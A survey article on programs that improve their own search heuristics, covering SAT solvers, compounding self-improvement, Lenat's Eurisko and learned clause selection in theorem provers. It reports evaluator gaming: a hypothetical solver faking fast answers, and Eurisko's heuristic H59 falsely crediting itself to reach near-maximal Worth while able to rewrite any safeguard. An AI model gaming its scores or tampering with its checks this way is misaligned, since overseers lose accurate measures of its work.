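# AI systems that improve their own search heuristics: gains, compounding and correctness

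## What a search heuristic is and how a program can improve its own

A search heuristic is a rule that decides what a computer search tries next, or what it skips, without proof that the choice is the best. Programs need such rules because many useful problems have far more candidate answers than any machine could examine. A theorem prover looks for logical steps that lead from axioms to a conclusion. A compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, looks for a faster arrangement of those instructions. Neural architecture search looks for a good layout for a neural network. For a long time people wrote these heuristics by hand, through years of trial and error. Since the 1950s researchers have also built programs that learn or rewrite their own heuristics, and these are small, measurable cases of a machine improving itself.

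A bolder idea is that self-improvement might compound. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky later defined recursive self-improvement as growth in a system's capacity to improve, rather than in its score on a task. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved the change beneficial. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that such proofs are generally impractical. Later systems measure the effect of a change instead.

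### Search by backtracking

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is a very simple setting in which to see a heuristic at work. A SAT problem is a formula made up of variables that can be true or false and clauses that each list alternatives. For example, the clause (a or not b) holds if a is true or b is false. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes every clause hold. Programs that search for such an assignment are called SAT solvers, and engineers use them to look for faults in hardware and software designs. No known method is fast on every formula, but by 2017 solvers could handle formulas with millions of clauses (Heule and Kullmann, *The Science of Brute Force*, 2017).

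*The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic procedure, backtracking. The solver picks a variable, gives it a value and works out what follows. When the values so far leave only one way to satisfy a clause, the solver assigns the value that satisfies it, a step called unit propagation. If a clause can no longer be satisfied, the search has hit a dead end, and the solver returns to its most recent choice with an untried value and tries that value. If both values of the first variable lead only to dead ends, the formula is unsatisfiable. The procedure doesn't specify which variable to pick next, so a branching heuristic makes that choice.

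Take these five clauses:

(a or b), (a or not b), (not a or c), (not a or not c), (d or e)

Suppose the heuristic picks a first. If a is true, the third clause forces c to be true, and the fourth clause fails. If a is false, the first clause forces b to be true, and the second clause fails. Both values of a fail, so the solver has shown that the formula is unsatisfiable without trying values for d or e.

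Now suppose the heuristic picks d first and a second. With d true, the fifth clause holds and the other four are just as they were, so the solver tries both values of a and meets the same two dead ends. It goes back to d and makes it false, which forces e to be true, and then tries both values of a all over again. The count is now four dead ends, for the same verdict. (Without unit propagation the counts would be at least four and eight.)

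Branching on unrelated variables first doubles the work in this small example, and each further unrelated clause doubles it again. If the formula has ten clauses like (d or e), each with its own pair of variables, a solver that branches on those variables first will meet 2,048 dead ends. With twenty, it will meet about two million. A solver that starts from a will still meet only two. Modern solvers limit the waste by learning from conflicts. After the first dead end under d, such a solver infers that a must be false whatever the value of d, and adds this as a new clause so that it doesn't repeat the same search.

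Even with learning, the choice of heuristic matters a great deal on hard problems. In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that any colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,825 in two colours contains three numbers of the same colour with a² + b² = c². There are 2^7825 colourings, too many to try one by one. Heule and Kullmann estimate that a branching heuristic made for this problem cut the number of cases at least a hundredfold compared with the alternatives. People had tuned the heuristic's three constants by hand.

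### When a heuristic can change the answer

A solver is sound if every answer it gives is correct, and complete if it finds an answer whenever one exists, given enough time. Backtracking is both under any branching heuristic, because the heuristic only sets the order of the cases and the solver reports "unsatisfiable" only after it has ruled out all of them. Replacing a good branching heuristic with coin flips could make the search impractically long, but it would not change the verdict. This makes a branching heuristic unusually safe for a program to alter.

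The protection does not always extend to completeness. Some heuristics determine when to stop, and a solver that stops after an hour and reports "unknown" is still sound but no longer complete. Local search, which starts from a full assignment and keeps adjusting it, is incomplete by design because it can find a satisfying assignment but can never establish that none exists.

Skipping cases is worse because it can make the solver give a wrong answer. Removing the second clause, (a or not b), from the example makes the formula satisfiable, with a false, b true and d true. If a heuristic had learned to discard every branch in which a is false, perhaps because such branches had seldom been useful, the solver would meet one dead end and wrongly report "unsatisfiable". On the original five clauses, the same shortcut gives the right answer with half the dead ends. A solver would therefore improve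 its score on a benchmark of formulas like the original by becoming unsound.

The same risk arises when the heuristic is code that something else may rewrite. A function that should only choose a variable can, through a bug, also delete a clause or overwrite a value. The argument about the order of cases then no longer guarantees a correct result.

One remedy is to prove the solver correct. Heule and Kullmann note that this had produced solvers too slow for most practical work, because the proofs did not cover the low-level tricks that make a solver fast. A more successful remedy is to have the solver output a certificate, which is evidence for its answer, and to have a separate and much simpler program, called a checker, use it to test whether the answer is correct. If the answer is "satisfiable", the certificate is the assignment, and the checker only has to confirm that it satisfies every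 clause. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", the certificate must be a proof. A short proof is enough in the example, because the first two clauses together imply that a is true and the next two imply that a is false, which is a contradiction. That proof is valid whether the solver started from a or from d, so a checker can accept it without relying on the heuristic.

Solvers did not always supply such proofs. Fichte and colleagues recount that in the first SAT competitions, organisers could expose a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer only if a rival solver found a valid assignment for the same formula. Standard proof formats have since made these answers checkable. However, a checker ensures only soundness. If a new heuristic makes the solver run out of time, the solver returns no answer and no certificate to check.

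Many searches have no single right answer. A checker can decide whether a delivery schedule is legal, but some legal schedules are better than others. In such cases, a poor heuristic slows the search and also makes the result worse.

### Four depths of self-improvement

Improving a heuristic takes an improver, which proposes changes, and an evaluator, which judges them. The improver can be a learning algorithm, an evolutionary loop that mutates and selects programs, a language model, or the solver itself. The evaluator is the program that scores a changed solver, for example by its running time on a benchmark. In each round, the improver proposes a change, the evaluator tests it, and the system keeps or rejects it. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use "improver" more broadly, for the whole mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes.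 Separating the two is useful because many failures start with the evaluator. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, point out that "better" in any self-improving system means better according to some evaluator.

An evaluator also cannot replace a checker. A solver that instantly answered "unsatisfiable" to every formula would rank first under an evaluator that measured only running time. This is evaluator gaming, which means raising the score without doing the task the score was meant to measure.

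The shallowest kind of self-improvement is tuning parameters, which changes a rule's numbers but not its form, as with the three constants in the colouring problem. A program can do this by trying different values and keeping those that make the search fastest.

A solver can also learn from its own past runs. Most modern SAT solvers do a modest version of this, raising the priority of a variable each time it takes part in a conflict. But if the solver discards those priorities when the run ends, it starts the next problem no better than before. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore excludes adaptation that lasts only for a single attempt and requires that experience leave a retained change. An early neural architecture search meets this test, because the controller network that proposed layouts was trained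 on the accuracy of the resulting networks. The rule that trained the controller was written by its designers and did not change.

Rewriting the heuristic's code is an even deeper change, because the improver can produce rules that nobody listed as options. Genetic programming, which evolves small programs from supplied building blocks, did this before language models existed. Language models can work from a description of the problem, the existing code and the results of running it. Some systems let the model rewrite one designated function, while others let it rewrite a whole solver. More freedom does not guarantee a larger gain. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents EAX, an expert-written solver for the travelling salesman problem, which is the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The agents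 improved EAX, but no more than a simple parameter adjustment would have.

The deepest kind of improvement changes the improver, the part of the system that proposes changes. If a second program improves the improver, that second program remains fixed, and adding a third only moves the problem up a level. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this regress by putting the part that solves tasks and the part that modifies the system into one program, all of which the system can edit. In the paper's main experiments, however, the system could not change the evaluator or the rule for choosing which version to build on.

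### Closed loops and compounding

A loop is closed when the improved solver becomes part of the improver for the next round. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) draws the line in the same place, asking whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next one. If a language model rewrites the branching heuristic of a SAT solver, the solver gets faster but the language model does not get any better at writing heuristics, and the loop stays open. If a coding agent edits its own code, the edited agent makes the next edit, and the loop is closed. (Some writers, Chen and colleagues among them, use "closed loop" for a loop that no human reviews. That is a separate matter: a parameter tuner can run unattended for a year without ever improving the tuner.)

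A program that modifies itself does not necessarily improve at an accelerating rate. Zhang and colleagues explain that coding agents are a favourable case because both the test tasks and self-modification are programming tasks, so skill at one tends to carry over to the other. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not become better at modifying itself as a result. More generally, Liu and colleagues note that an update strategy can produce steadily better agents without itself improving.

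Compounding, the stronger property, means that a gain in one round makes the next round's gain larger or easier to find, with outside resources held fixed. A solver that gets ten per cent faster in each of ten rounds has a large total gain, but if an unchanged improver found all ten steps, the gains did not compound in this sense, because none of them helped find the next. The test is whether the improved system finds the next improvement faster than the original would with an equal budget.

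An invented example shows why the question includes "than the original would". Suppose the first ten per cent improvement took 100 trials. With the easy ideas gone, the original improver would need 150 trials to find the next ten per cent, while the improved system needs 120. Progress has slowed, but the loop still compounds because the first gain meant that the second took fewer trials. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, sets a stricter standard. The new system must need less work for a comparable further improvement than its predecessor needed, or achieve a larger improvement with the same resources. The improved system in the example fails the first test because it needs 120 trials where its predecessor needed 100. Sunehag also notes that if an improvement of a given size takes 100 steps at first, and each round saves at least one whole step, the number of steps can fall at most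 99 times. Any longer run of such gains has to come from larger improvements or different inputs. Whether either kind of compounding would produce acceleration depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, which is a question for growth models.

"Equal budgets" must cover every outside resource: computing time, money, human help, and the underlying language model. Switching to a stronger model halfway through will make later rounds look better for reasons unrelated to the loop.

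Few groups have run the comparison, partly because of the cost. Srikanth and colleagues, at the company Weco AI, ran it with a research agent whose code had been rewritten automatically over several rounds. A different, human-engineered agent had proposed every change, so the research agent had not yet improved itself. They then tested both agents as improvers, starting from the same code and giving each agent three runs of 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one. The improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps and the human-engineered one in about 40, which suggests that the improved agent may be the faster improver. With only three runs per agent, Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive, and they judged further runs prohibitively expensive.

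Three questions therefore apply to every system of this kind, whatever its depth. How large was the gain on a held-out test (problems that played no part in the improvement), against a competitor that had also had some tuning? Did the gain compound, or did a fixed improver keep finding more improvements? While the heuristic changed, was correctness protected by a search procedure that stays sound under any ordering, by a checker that examined each answer, or only by an evaluator's score?

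## Eurisko: a program of the 1970s and 1980s that wrote its own heuristics

Eurisko grew out of an earlier program that ran short of useful heuristics. In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote the Automated Mathematician, or AM, which looked for interesting ideas in elementary mathematics. In *AM*, Lenat (1976) treated this kind of discovery as a heuristic search. The program started with about a hundred concepts from set theory and more than two hundred heuristics. One heuristic took any interesting operation on two inputs and gave it the same input twice, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. AM then collected examples of each new concept and looked for patterns in them. It proposed conjectures but did not prove them.

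*Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) reports that AM defined two hundred new concepts in one hour-long run. About half were recognisable mathematics, including the natural numbers, the primes and the fact that every number has a unique prime factorisation. But AM's heuristics helped less as it moved further from set theory, and they did not keep it away from dead ends such as numbers that are both odd and even. Each new field seemed to need its own heuristics, which AM could not produce. Lenat's plan for Eurisko, which he conceived in 1976, was to have such a program explore heuristics as one more subject.

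### Heuristics as objects

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that stored everything it worked on in one format, from prime numbers to weapons in a war game. Each concept had a record called a unit, made up of named fields called slots. The unit for an energy gun had slots for the categories it belonged to, the damage it did and the person who had typed it in. A slot called Worth held a score from 0 to 1000. Eurisko kept a separate score, MyWorth, for how useful the unit had been to the program. After many simulated battles, the energy gun's Worth had fallen from 500 to 100 because it was a poor weapon, while its MyWorth had fallen only to 400.

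Eurisko kept a separate agenda of tasks for each broad topic. Each agenda ranked its tasks by priority and recorded the reasons for each task. The program chose a topic, took the top task, found the heuristics that might help and ran them. A heuristic could fill in a slot, create a new unit or add another task to an agenda. Eurisko also recorded how long each heuristic took and what it produced.

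Heuristics were also units, with slots and Worth scores, so a heuristic could modify other heuristics or even itself. In the 1982 paper, Lenat and his co-authors give the example of a rule for looking for specialised versions of anything that was sometimes useful but sometimes just slow. The rule fitted its own description, so Eurisko applied it to itself and produced a narrower rule, for things that were usually just slow. In the terms used earlier, the solver and the improver were the same program and the loop was closed.

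### Why small changes worked in mathematics

Treating heuristics like mathematical concepts failed at first. AM had stored each concept as a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. The program for "set of sets" checked that its input was a set and that every element was a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gave a program for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small blind edits to a two-line definition often gave another meaningful one. As AM's definitions grew to half a page, the same edits mostly stopped working.

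At first, each heuristic had one block of code for its conditions and one for its actions, and many of these blocks ran to more than a page. A small edit to a page of code usually breaks it. Lenat reports that the heuristics produced by such edits were almost always useless, and often worse than useless.

Lenat's remedy was to break up the blocks of code. For example, many heuristics ended by printing a message, so he gave them a separate slot for it. Many others began by testing whether the current task was a simulation of some particular thing. Eurisko itself proposed a slot for this test, and a heuristic then only had to name the thing, such as "physical device". Over about six years the average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits again produced a high proportion of useful variants. Lenat gives no before-and-after count for heuristics, and the program changed in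 other ways over those years, so it is uncertain how much the shorter code helped.

In one example of the loop, a heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic called for generalising anything with such a record. H12 had two tests of whether it applied, a quick one to screen out hopeless cases and a slower, stricter one. Eurisko changed the AND between the quick test's conditions to OR, so that meeting any one condition was enough. The new version passed the quick test much more often but passed the strict test no more often than before, and the quick test took about as long to run, so Eurisko deleted the new version.

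Eurisko then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, another prohibited generalising the quick test, and a third prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Because a single failure is weak evidence for such broad rules, Eurisko followed each of them only some of the time and recorded how they performed. The first rule and a variant of the second survived. These were heuristics about how to change heuristics, so Eurisko had improved part of its own method for improving heuristics.

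Useful additions were uncommon. In about 500 hours on mathematics, Eurisko considered another thousand concepts and found 200 of them interesting. Eleven were valuable new heuristics and seven were useful new kinds of slot, but none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

### Fleets and chips

Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Lenat entered 146 concepts from them by hand and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko then varied the fleet, simulated battles, compared the winners with the losers and wrote design rules based on the differences. One of these design rules was that the best value for almost any design choice was just short of the most extreme one allowed.

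The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with small missiles. It won the national tournament in 1981 against opponents who had mostly brought about twenty large ships. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Many of the program's ideas exploited loopholes. Under the 1981 rules, the first hit on a crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko gave ships that needed 99 people a crew of 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. This was a legitimate solution because the aim was to win under those rules, but it was not a discovery about naval warfare.

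Lenat helped the program do this. During its 1,300 hours of computing time, he went through the results about every 12 hours, deleting heuristics that looked wrong and rewarding those that looked good. He credited himself with 60 per cent of the 1981 win and Eurisko with 40 per cent, and thought that neither could have won alone. One morning, for example, he found that a tiny lifeboat had survived the destruction of its fleet because nothing could hit it. Lenat and colleagues write that Eurisko had not fully recognised the value of this ship, and that they made sure the tournament fleet included one. In the final, Lenat explained to the opponent how such a ship could hold off defeat indefinitely while the rest of the fleet made repairs, and the opponent surrendered.

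A regional tournament in early 1982 offers the best evidence that earlier gains made later ones easier. The organisers announced a dozen rule changes only a couple of days beforehand. Eurisko produced a winning fleet in two days, whereas the first fleet had taken a month of nightly runs. Lenat and colleagues credit the design heuristics it had saved. That is plausible, but nobody tested the original program on the new rules for the same two days, and Lenat had about eight months between the fleets to learn what worked.

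Chip design was a harder test of search. Eurisko built circuits out of small tiles of metal and semiconductor stacked in three dimensions. Without heuristics, it tried a design every 0.9 seconds. With about a hundred heuristics, it took 30 seconds per design, but six of its first twelve designs were valuable. All six came from a heuristic that made existing devices more symmetrical. One of them was new to the team and computed two basic logic functions, NAND and OR, at the same time. James Gibbons, an engineer at Stanford and one of the paper's authors, made working copies of it in April 1982. He had already invented another of the six independently.

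The size of the gain is much less clear because the published figures conflict. The 1982 paper puts the success rate without heuristics at less than one in a billion in one passage and at one in 10,000 in another. The first figure must be an extrapolation, since a billion designs would have taken 250,000 hours and the team ran the program for thousands. With heuristics, the 1982 paper gives a rate of one in ten and the 1983 paper about one in 500. If heuristics raised the rate from one in 10,000 to one in ten, the average time per success fell from two and a half hours to five minutes. If they raised it only to one in 500, the average time rose to about four hours. The comparison also measures the value of having heuristics rather than of improving them. The symmetry rule was one of a stock of general heuristics from earlier projects, and the paper does not say whether a person or the program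 wrote it.

### What went wrong

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, and it soon had a Worth of 999, close to the maximum. Lenat could not see at first why its Worth was so high. Whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, although it had contributed nothing. This evaluator gaming was hard to stop because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard that Lenat might add. He eventually made a small layer of code inaccessible to them.

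The protected layer limited Eurisko's self-modification in a way Lenat had not planned at the start. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) points out that Eurisko could revise even the heuristics that judged what was worth pursuing, which is how a heuristic could gain control of the standard used to score it. Protecting some code stops heuristics from rewriting it but does not make the scores accurate, and Lenat reports no test of whether later heuristics found other ways to inflate them.

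Another heuristic was that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and that Eurisko should delete them. By luck, this heuristic was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

Lenat had also stored the program's main control loop as units, hoping Eurisko would improve it. Storing it this way helped the program explain what it was doing and detect rules that ran too slowly. Eurisko could add rules about changing heuristics, as it did after H12, but every attempt to let it change its control code led to bugs, and it never rewrote that code successfully.

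Eurisko sometimes made mistakes when it tried to speed up its own code. One of its general heuristics replaced a function with a faster one if the faster one could often do the same job, even if not always. For example, it replaced the Lisp function EQUAL with the faster EQ. EQUAL tests whether two things have the same contents, while EQ tests whether they are the same object in the computer's memory, so EQ treats two separate copies of a list as different even though their contents match. Most of these replacements introduced bugs, although a few were improvements.

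In a related change, Eurisko tried running EQ first and EQUAL only if EQ failed. This cannot change the answer, because anything that passes EQ also passes EQUAL. To Lenat's surprise, the change made the test faster, which exposed a flaw in that version of Lisp that was fixed at once.

Self-modification also damaged the evaluator in the chip project. Eurisko introduced a bug into its own code that made it sometimes treat the left edge of a circuit, turned upside down, as the neighbour of the right edge. It then reported that one design was a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, when the design would have worked only if twisted into a Möbius strip. Lenat and colleagues found the error only after buying coloured bathroom tiles and building the design by hand.

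### Why it stalled

Eurisko became a stock example in arguments about runaway self-improvement, although its own improvement was not of that kind. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown emphasise representation, the form in which a program stores its knowledge. In their view, AM did well because Lisp happened to suit mathematics, and Eurisko needed an equally suitable language for heuristics. Any fixed language will fit less well as a program moves into new areas, so Eurisko also had to keep inventing slots. Lenat says that it rarely invented slots specific to a particular field. AM's history fits this account, since its success rate fell as its definitions grew. But Lenat acknowledged that using these lessons to explain the two programs was circular, because he had drawn the lessons from them.

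Ken Haase at MIT rebuilt parts of both programs and reached a different explanation. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, argues that a discovery program stalls when it cannot build further concepts from its new ones. His main example is the AM heuristic that produced the idea of number. It took lists of the same length and replaced every element with the same symbol, so a list of three things became three identical marks. Lenat named these lists of marks "Numbers". The heuristic could recognise only a few simple kinds of pattern in lists, and the marks had no structure left for it to work on, so it succeeded only once. Haase's account is stronger for being based on a rebuilt program, but he had not yet shown that his own system, Cyrano, could continue past the point where AM stopped.

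Lenat came to see a shortage of knowledge as the main obstacle. According to a LessWrong entry by Alex_Altair, Dixon-Luinenburg and cubefox, Eurisko needed many hand-entered concepts and heuristics for every new field, which led Lenat to start Cyc, a database of millions of common-sense concepts. The 146 units for Traveller, each about half a page long, show how much work this took. But a lack of concepts cannot fully explain Eurisko's limits, because it had about 200 concepts in mathematics and still found no powerful heuristics specific to that field. Lenat suspected that people had already explored elementary mathematics too thoroughly, or that he had organised the program's knowledge of it too rigidly.

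*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) cites a 1987 argument by Jürgen Schmidhuber that systems like Eurisko depended on their users to interpret results and remove bad heuristics. Lenat's morning reviews support this. If Eurisko could not reliably tell good heuristics from bad ones, a better language for writing them would have produced more candidates but no better way to choose among them.

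Some critics doubted how much even AM had done by itself. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, called its techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance, and complained that AI researchers often built striking programs without making clear what theory the programs embodied. Haase's analysis partly supports the doubt about how much AM did by itself, since its step from sets to numbers depended on a very specialised heuristic and on Lenat's interpretation of the result. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, accepted that AM's behaviour was novel but called AM a methodological failure, because nobody had run follow-up studies of why it succeeded and why it stopped.

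For decades such studies were difficult because Lenat closely guarded Eurisko's code and later said that he had kept no copy. He died in August 2023, and that November an enthusiast searched for file names mentioned in Lenat's thesis and found AM, Eurisko and files related to Traveller in an archive of old Stanford computer files. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives* describes the discovery and reports that another user, seveno4, soon ran Eurisko "with almost no changes". In *EURISKO*, seveno4 has published the code with instructions for running it on a revived version of the original Lisp system.

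The recovered code shows that Eurisko was a working program, but neither release includes a report of anyone reproducing the fleet or chip results. Lenat did that work on machines at Xerox, so the files from Stanford may not include the version that won the tournaments. Running the program without a person reviewing its heuristics each morning would at least show how much it could do alone.

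## Logic provers that learn from the proofs they have found

Eurisko relied on Lenat to separate its good heuristics from its bad ones. A theorem prover can do this more easily, because a finished proof shows which steps of the search the proof needed. Since 2007, Josef Urban and colleagues, mostly in Prague, have built provers that learn from their own proofs. They have tested most of these provers on theorems from the Mizar Mathematical Library, a large collection of mathematics written in a language that computers can check.

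### How a saturation prover works

The provers E and Vampire work by contradiction. They add the denial of the conjecture to the axioms, rewrite everything as clauses and derive consequences until two clauses contradict each other. To prove that 4 is even, a prover might start with three clauses:

- 0 is even
- x is not even, or x + 2 is even
- 4 is not even

The second clause holds for every x, and the third negates the conjecture. The prover keeps processed and unprocessed clauses in separate pools. At each step it picks an unprocessed clause, combines it with the processed ones and adds any consequences to the unprocessed pool. After picking the first two clauses, it has derived "2 is even". Picking "2 is even" gives "4 is even", and picking "4 is even" gives "6 is even". Once the prover has picked both "4 is even" and "4 is not even", it has a contradiction and therefore a proof. This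 method is called saturation because, without a contradiction, the prover would continue until it had nothing new to derive.

Clause selection, the choice of which clause to process next, is the search heuristic. Even in this example the prover can waste steps on 6, 8 and 10, and on a real problem it may generate millions of clauses and process only thousands. Traditional selection rules favour short clauses or old ones, and E alternates between several rules.

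A finished search provides examples for training a better rule for picking clauses. *ENIGMA* (2017) introduced a system of that name, built into the prover E, which labels clauses by whether they took part in the proof. If the prover picked "6 is even" during the search but the proof didn't use it, that clause becomes a negative example, while the clauses in the proof become positive ones. A learning algorithm trains a model to tell the two kinds apart. The prover then uses the model to try every problem in the library, including those it failed on before, and any new proofs are added to the training data for the next round. Each improved prover therefore helps train the next one, although the learning algorithm stays the same.

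### MaLARea: learning which theorems to use

The first of these loops, MaLARea (the Machine Learner for Automated Reasoning), learns which axioms to give a prover before the search begins. A new theorem may depend on any of the thousands already in the library, but a prover that receives all of them as axioms usually generates too many consequences to find a proof. Urban presented MaLARea in a workshop volume, *Empirically Successful Automated Reasoning in Large Theories* (Sutcliffe, Urban and Schulz, 2007). It runs the provers E and SPASS, learns from their proofs which axioms tend to help with which symbols, and then retries the unsolved problems with different numbers of axioms and different time limits.

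Urban tested MaLARea on 252 Mizar problems with a total limit of 21 hours, or 300 seconds per problem. With 300 seconds each, E solved 89, SPASS solved 81, and together they solved 104. MaLARea solved 142. A version limited to 4 seconds per attempt still solved 131 and finished in five hours, so extra computing time does not explain the gain. Some of the gain came from using fewer axioms, since one early pass chose them by shared symbols without any learning.

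In one run, a proof that MaLARea took a long time to find, with 128 axioms and a 4-second limit, led to two more proofs under a 1-second limit, and then to a third. This looks like compounding, but it involves only a few proofs.

### ENIGMA on the whole Mizar library

In *Hammering Mizar by Learning Clause Guidance*, Jakubův and Urban (2019) ran ENIGMA on 57,880 Mizar problems with a limit of 10 seconds each. Every problem came with a small set of relevant premises, so the experiment tested clause selection alone. The baseline was a single E strategy, a fixed set of search settings, that an evolutionary program had already tuned. The learned model had 200 decision trees. In the runs below, it chose about half of the clauses and the old rules chose the rest.

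| Version | Problems proved | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14,933 | |
| Round 1 | 20,366 | +5,433 |
| Round 2 | 22,839 | +2,473 |
| Round 3 | 23,467 | +628 |
| Round 4 | 23,753 | +286 |
| Round 4 with deeper trees | 25,397 | +1,644 |

The gains shrank quickly. The last row uses the same training data as the one above it, but Jakubův and Urban let each tree apply up to 16 tests to a clause instead of 9. This change added more than the third and fourth rounds combined. The loop had slowed partly because the trees were too simple, a limit that the researchers relaxed by hand.

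The system trained on proofs from the same library, so these totals are not a held-out test. Each newly solved problem is still some evidence of generalisation, because it had supplied no proof to learn from. *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2023) gives stronger evidence, from 13,370 theorems in articles that were new to the library since the version used for training. In 120 seconds per problem, ENIGMA proved 5,934 of them and E's standard schedule of strategies proved 3,751. More than half of the theorems contained new terminology, but this did not hurt ENIGMA, because it used a method from *ENIGMA Anonymous* (2020) that ignores the names of symbols and learns only from how formulas use them. However, ENIGMA had graphics processors to run its neural network, so its 58 per cent advantage is not purely a gain from better selection.

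### Learning, computing time and more strategies

Jakubův and Urban's 2019 figures let us compare learning with two simpler ways of proving more theorems. Tripling the baseline's time to 30 seconds added only 621 problems. Running six tuned strategies for 10 seconds each raised the total to 22,068. The best learned version beat the six strategies in a sixth of their total time, proving 25,397 problems in 10 seconds, and it proved 26,107 in 60 seconds. But these time limits exclude training, which took almost 12 days of processor time for the final model. Vampire's competition portfolio, a schedule of many different strategies, had earlier proved 27,842 problems in 300 seconds.

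Programs can also improve a strategy portfolio. *Machine Learner for Automated Reasoning 0.4 and 0.5* (Kaliszyk, Urban and Vyskočil, 2014) describes a version of MaLARea that used new strategies for the prover E, produced by an evolutionary program, BliStr. It solved 257 of 400 competition problems, against 214 without the new strategies. A bug lost 17 of the 257 proofs before delivery, and MaLARea missed first place as a result. This version did not learn to select clauses inside the prover.

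Learned clause selection adds less when a prover already uses varied strategies. Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues compared portfolios on 2,896 problems for which the system also had to choose the premises. With 420 seconds per problem, a portfolio of evolved E strategies solved 1,582. ENIGMA solved 1,610 with decision trees and 1,670 with a neural network, gains of about 2 and 6 per cent, compared with 70 per cent in the single-strategy experiment.

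The best-known figure from this work calls for the same caution. Between June 2020 and September 2021, the share of Mizar theorems that at least one method had proved, given the premises, rose from 65.7 to 75.5 per cent. The prove-and-learn loop ran for months of that period and trained on more than three million proofs. But the researchers also built new versions of ENIGMA, trimmed the premises, added Vampire runs and raised some time limits. The total is cumulative, so it can only go up, and the loop's contribution cannot be worked out from it.

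### rlCoP: starting without the hand-made rules

A learned selector built on a tuned strategy benefits from years of human work. In *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018) removed most of that work before adding learning. They started from leanCoP, a prover whose core fits in seven lines of code. It builds a proof as a tree in which every branch must end in a contradiction. The researchers removed the rule that makes leanCoP try short proofs before long ones, which left a prover that chose its steps at random.

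Their system, rlCoP, replaces the missing rule with Monte Carlo tree search, which makes many trial runs and returns more often to steps that have turned out well. At each point it takes the step with the highest value of

w/n + 2p√(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the search has tried the step, w is the total reward from those trials, and N is the number of times the search has visited the point where it chooses among steps. The first term favours steps with a good record, and the second favours steps that the search has seldom tried. A learned model called the policy provides p, an estimate of how likely the step is to lead to a proof. The rewards come from a second model, which estimates the chance of completing an unfinished proof.

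Kaliszyk and colleagues trained rlCoP on 29,272 Mizar problems and tested it on 3,252 others, allowing 200,000 inference steps per problem. The random prover solved 431, tree search without learning solved 804, and a standard version of leanCoP solved 1,143. rlCoP solved 1,354, 1,519, 1,566, 1,595 and 1,624 in its first five rounds, and between 1,577 and 1,621 in each of the next five. The paper's reported gain of 42 per cent over leanCoP uses the fifth round, which had the best test score, though the tenth solved only three fewer problems.

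Consulting the models cut rlCoP's speed to about a quarter of the baseline's, so the baseline could take about four times as many steps in the same time. Giving the baseline 20 times as many steps raised its total on the training and test problems together by only 20 per cent. With equal time, rlCoP would therefore probably still solve more problems than the baseline, though by less than the 42 per cent margin it had with equal steps. rlCoP proved no theorem that was new to machines, since stronger provers had already solved every problem in the set.

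### Learned selection in Vampire

More recently, the same group has moved to Vampire. Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, trained a neural network to choose all the prover's clauses. On TPTP, a standard collection of problems from many fields, Vampire solved 20 per cent more of the problems held out from training with this network than with the strategy the network had first learned from.

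Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, extended the test to problems from three proof assistants, with 25 rounds of training and about 12 seconds per problem. The number solved rose from 1,543 to 3,101 on 5,000 held-out Mizar problems, from 2,178 to 2,715 on 5,000 Isabelle problems, and from 399 to 772 on 5,000 Coq problems. The Isabelle score barely changed after the fifth round, while the Mizar score was still rising at the twenty-fifth. The network has about 250,000 parameters, far fewer than the language models that drive some other provers.

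Vampire's doubled Mizar score can't be compared directly with ENIGMA's 70 per cent gain because the baselines differ. ENIGMA started from a strategy that had already performed well on Mizar problems, while Vampire started from its general-purpose default. Chvalovský and colleagues found that tuning Vampire's ordinary settings also helped on Mizar, so the network was probably making up for some poor settings.

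Surprisingly, a model trained on one collection generally did worse on the others than Vampire did with no learned guidance. Chvalovský and colleagues suspect that each model mostly learns to handle the way its collection translates mathematics into clauses. ENIGMA's success on new Mizar articles is consistent with this, because those articles went through the same translation. A single model trained on all four collections for 17 days nearly matched the four specialised models.

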